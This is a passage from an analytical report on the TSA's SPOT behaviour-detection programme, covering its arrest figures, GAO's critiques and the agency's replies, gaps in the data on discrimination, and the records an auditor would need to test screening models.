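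### Whom SPOT caught

SPOT's arrests provide some evidence about what its indicators detected. The Intercept obtained records for a five-week period in 2007 at a major airport, and GAO compiled figures for 49 airports over two years.

| | One airport, five weeks in 2007 | 49 airports, fiscal years 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers referred for extra screening | 429 | About 61,000 |
| Referred on to police | 47 | About 8,700 |
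| Arrested | 16 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of first referrals | 4% | 0.6% |

Of the 16 people arrested in the five weeks, 14 were in the country illegally. Of the other two, one was drunk and assaulted an officer, and one had suspected drugs in his luggage. In several referrals, officers noted that the passenger was nervous because of his immigration status. People involved in the programme told The Intercept that the checklist drew partly on methods for catching smugglers and illegal immigrants.

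If so, nervousness may have been a real sign of a fear of being caught, but these passengers feared deportation. A model trained on the arrests would have learned to find frightened immigrants and would have passed a held-out test. The feature would still be spurious relative to SPOT's stated purpose.

The sample is small and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many people without papers walked past the officers unnoticed, or whether other airports had the same pattern. Later figures show a similar but weaker pattern. The travel news site Skift reported GAO's finding that 68 per cent of 353 arrests between November 2010 and April 2012 were for immigration offences, drug charges or outstanding warrants. It also reported that none of the 1,083 arrests in SPOT's first four and a half years was on a terrorism charge. That is limited evidence against SPOT, because even a perfect detector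 would catch no terrorists in a period when none tried to fly.

### The agency's defence

In 2013 GAO recommended that TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had valid evidence, but the Department of Homeland Security refused. GAO had relied partly on reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people told lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time. The department replied that most of those studies involved trivial lies in laboratories, which reveal little about someone on a suicide mission. It said that SPOT officers looked for fear and stress, not lies, and only referred people for more screening, as one of several layers of security. It also argued that GAO's statistical methods had introduced errors, and that the advisory committee had accepted the validation study's conclusion.

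Cotton (2015), a TSA security specialist, defends SPOT at greater length in *Strategic Improvements to TSA SPOT Program*. He argues that only the validation study tested SPOT's techniques as a whole, and he relies on its figure of nine times. He adds that SPOT may deter attackers and is not limited to particular weapons or explosives. But he also found poor hiring practices, inconsistent training and a lack of accountability measures.

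The objection to laboratory studies has some merit, although GAO pointed out that the reviews included high-stakes cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. But if those studies are irrelevant, the case for SPOT depends even more on the flawed validation study. The advisory committee's support adds little, because TSA did not show its members the individual indicators, the data or the final report. The department also cited a National Research Council report that found the scientific support strongest for linking behaviour to simple emotions. That does not help much, because many harmless people are afraid in airports and the same report found no support for linking behaviour to anything as complex as terrorist intent.

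Congress partly sided with GAO, and in March 2015 it withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency submitted evidence. TSA cut the list from 94 indicators to 36 and eventually cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 discussed research without presenting any of their own. Of the 20 that reported original research, five did not meet accepted standards and 12 were not relevant to the indicators TSA cited them for. The remaining three supported 8 of the 36 indicators, which left 28 without valid evidence. A lack of evidence does not prove that an indicator fails, but TSA had been using such indicators for ten years by then.

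After that report, the department offered examples of success. According to Denault, Plusquellec and colleagues (2020), in *The Analysis of Nonverbal Communication*, one was a passenger caught with 4.4 kilograms of cocaine, and the department argued that smugglers' methods could also hide explosives. Denault and colleagues call this an overreliance on anecdote. Searching enough passengers at random would also sometimes turn up cocaine, so the example has little value without a comparison to random searches.

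According to GAO, TSA ended SPOT's successor as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and began moving about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening. Denault and colleagues report that these officers were still to spend a few hours a day on behaviour analysis to keep up their skills. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that screeners could still refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception, and recommended closer checks for unlawful profiling. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), one speaker called for TSA to end behaviour detection entirely.

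### Data on discrimination

Neither critics nor defenders could settle whether SPOT officers had chosen passengers by race. In 2013, five of 25 officers GAO had picked at random said profiling was happening at their airports, and 20 said they had not seen it. GAO tried to check the records, but SPOT's database had no field for race or gender. A second database had a field for race, but officers filled it in inconsistently, and no common identifier linked the two databases.

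The same gap existed in passenger screening more generally. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2022) found that TSA did not collect the data on referrals for additional screening needed to check whether some groups were referred more often. Officials at all four airports GAO visited, and all seven outside organisations it interviewed, thought that body scanners or other practices could lead to more referrals for some groups. Their examples included transgender passengers, people with disabilities and people who wear religious headwear.

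By June 2023, TSA had installed new scanner software at about 340 airports, so officers no longer had to press a button for the passenger's gender. At about 20 airports, 27 per cent of passengers who used the updated machines received a pat-down, compared with about 52 per cent of passengers in the 2022 fiscal year. TSA also began using a form that records why a passenger received extra screening, how long it took, and whether the passenger wore a head covering or used a wheelchair. As of October 2023, GAO considered its recommendation to collect data partly addressed. Its recommendation to assess whether screening complied with TSA's rules against discrimination was still open, although TSA planned to analyse the new data.

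The fall in pat-downs is good for passengers, but the average rate can halve while the gap between two groups stays the same or widens. Measuring the gap would not take long. TSA would need about 1,300 people in each group to tell a pat-down rate of 27 per cent from one of 32 per cent, and it screened more than 1.5 million passengers a day in 2021. However, it had lacked the records to make the comparison.

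### The records these tests require

An agency has to decide what to record before anyone asks for a test, because it usually cannot reconstruct the information later.

| Record | What an auditor could not do without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, score and model version for a random sample of everyone screened | Calculate false alarm rates, or rescore a real case with one attribute changed |
| Training data and code, as they were when developers built the model | Remove a feature and retrain, or shuffle the labels |
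| Place, date and equipment for each training case | Hold out a site or a period, or shuffle labels within a site |
| Who labelled each known case, and on what evidence | Distinguish established threats from suspects |
| Whether officers chose a person by flag or at random, how they searched, and what they found, including nothing | Compare flagged people with a random group |
| The outcome of any later investigation | Find out whether a flag was right |
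| Group membership for a sample of people, with an identifier that links it to their scores | Compare false alarm rates between groups |

SPOT lacked several of these. TSA officials told GAO in 2013 that other agencies rarely, if ever, informed them how their investigations had ended. TSA therefore could not learn whether investigators had found anything in any of the 50 to 60 cases it had referred for possible links to terrorism.

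Keeping such records is risky, because a file that lists harmless travellers' religions and disabilities could do serious damage if it leaked, or if an officer used it to choose whom to search. To reduce the risk, the agency could give the auditor a random sample with names removed, which would be enough for many of these tests, and keep group membership in a separate file that screening officers cannot open. If a model uses names as a feature, however, the auditor would need the names to reproduce its scores.
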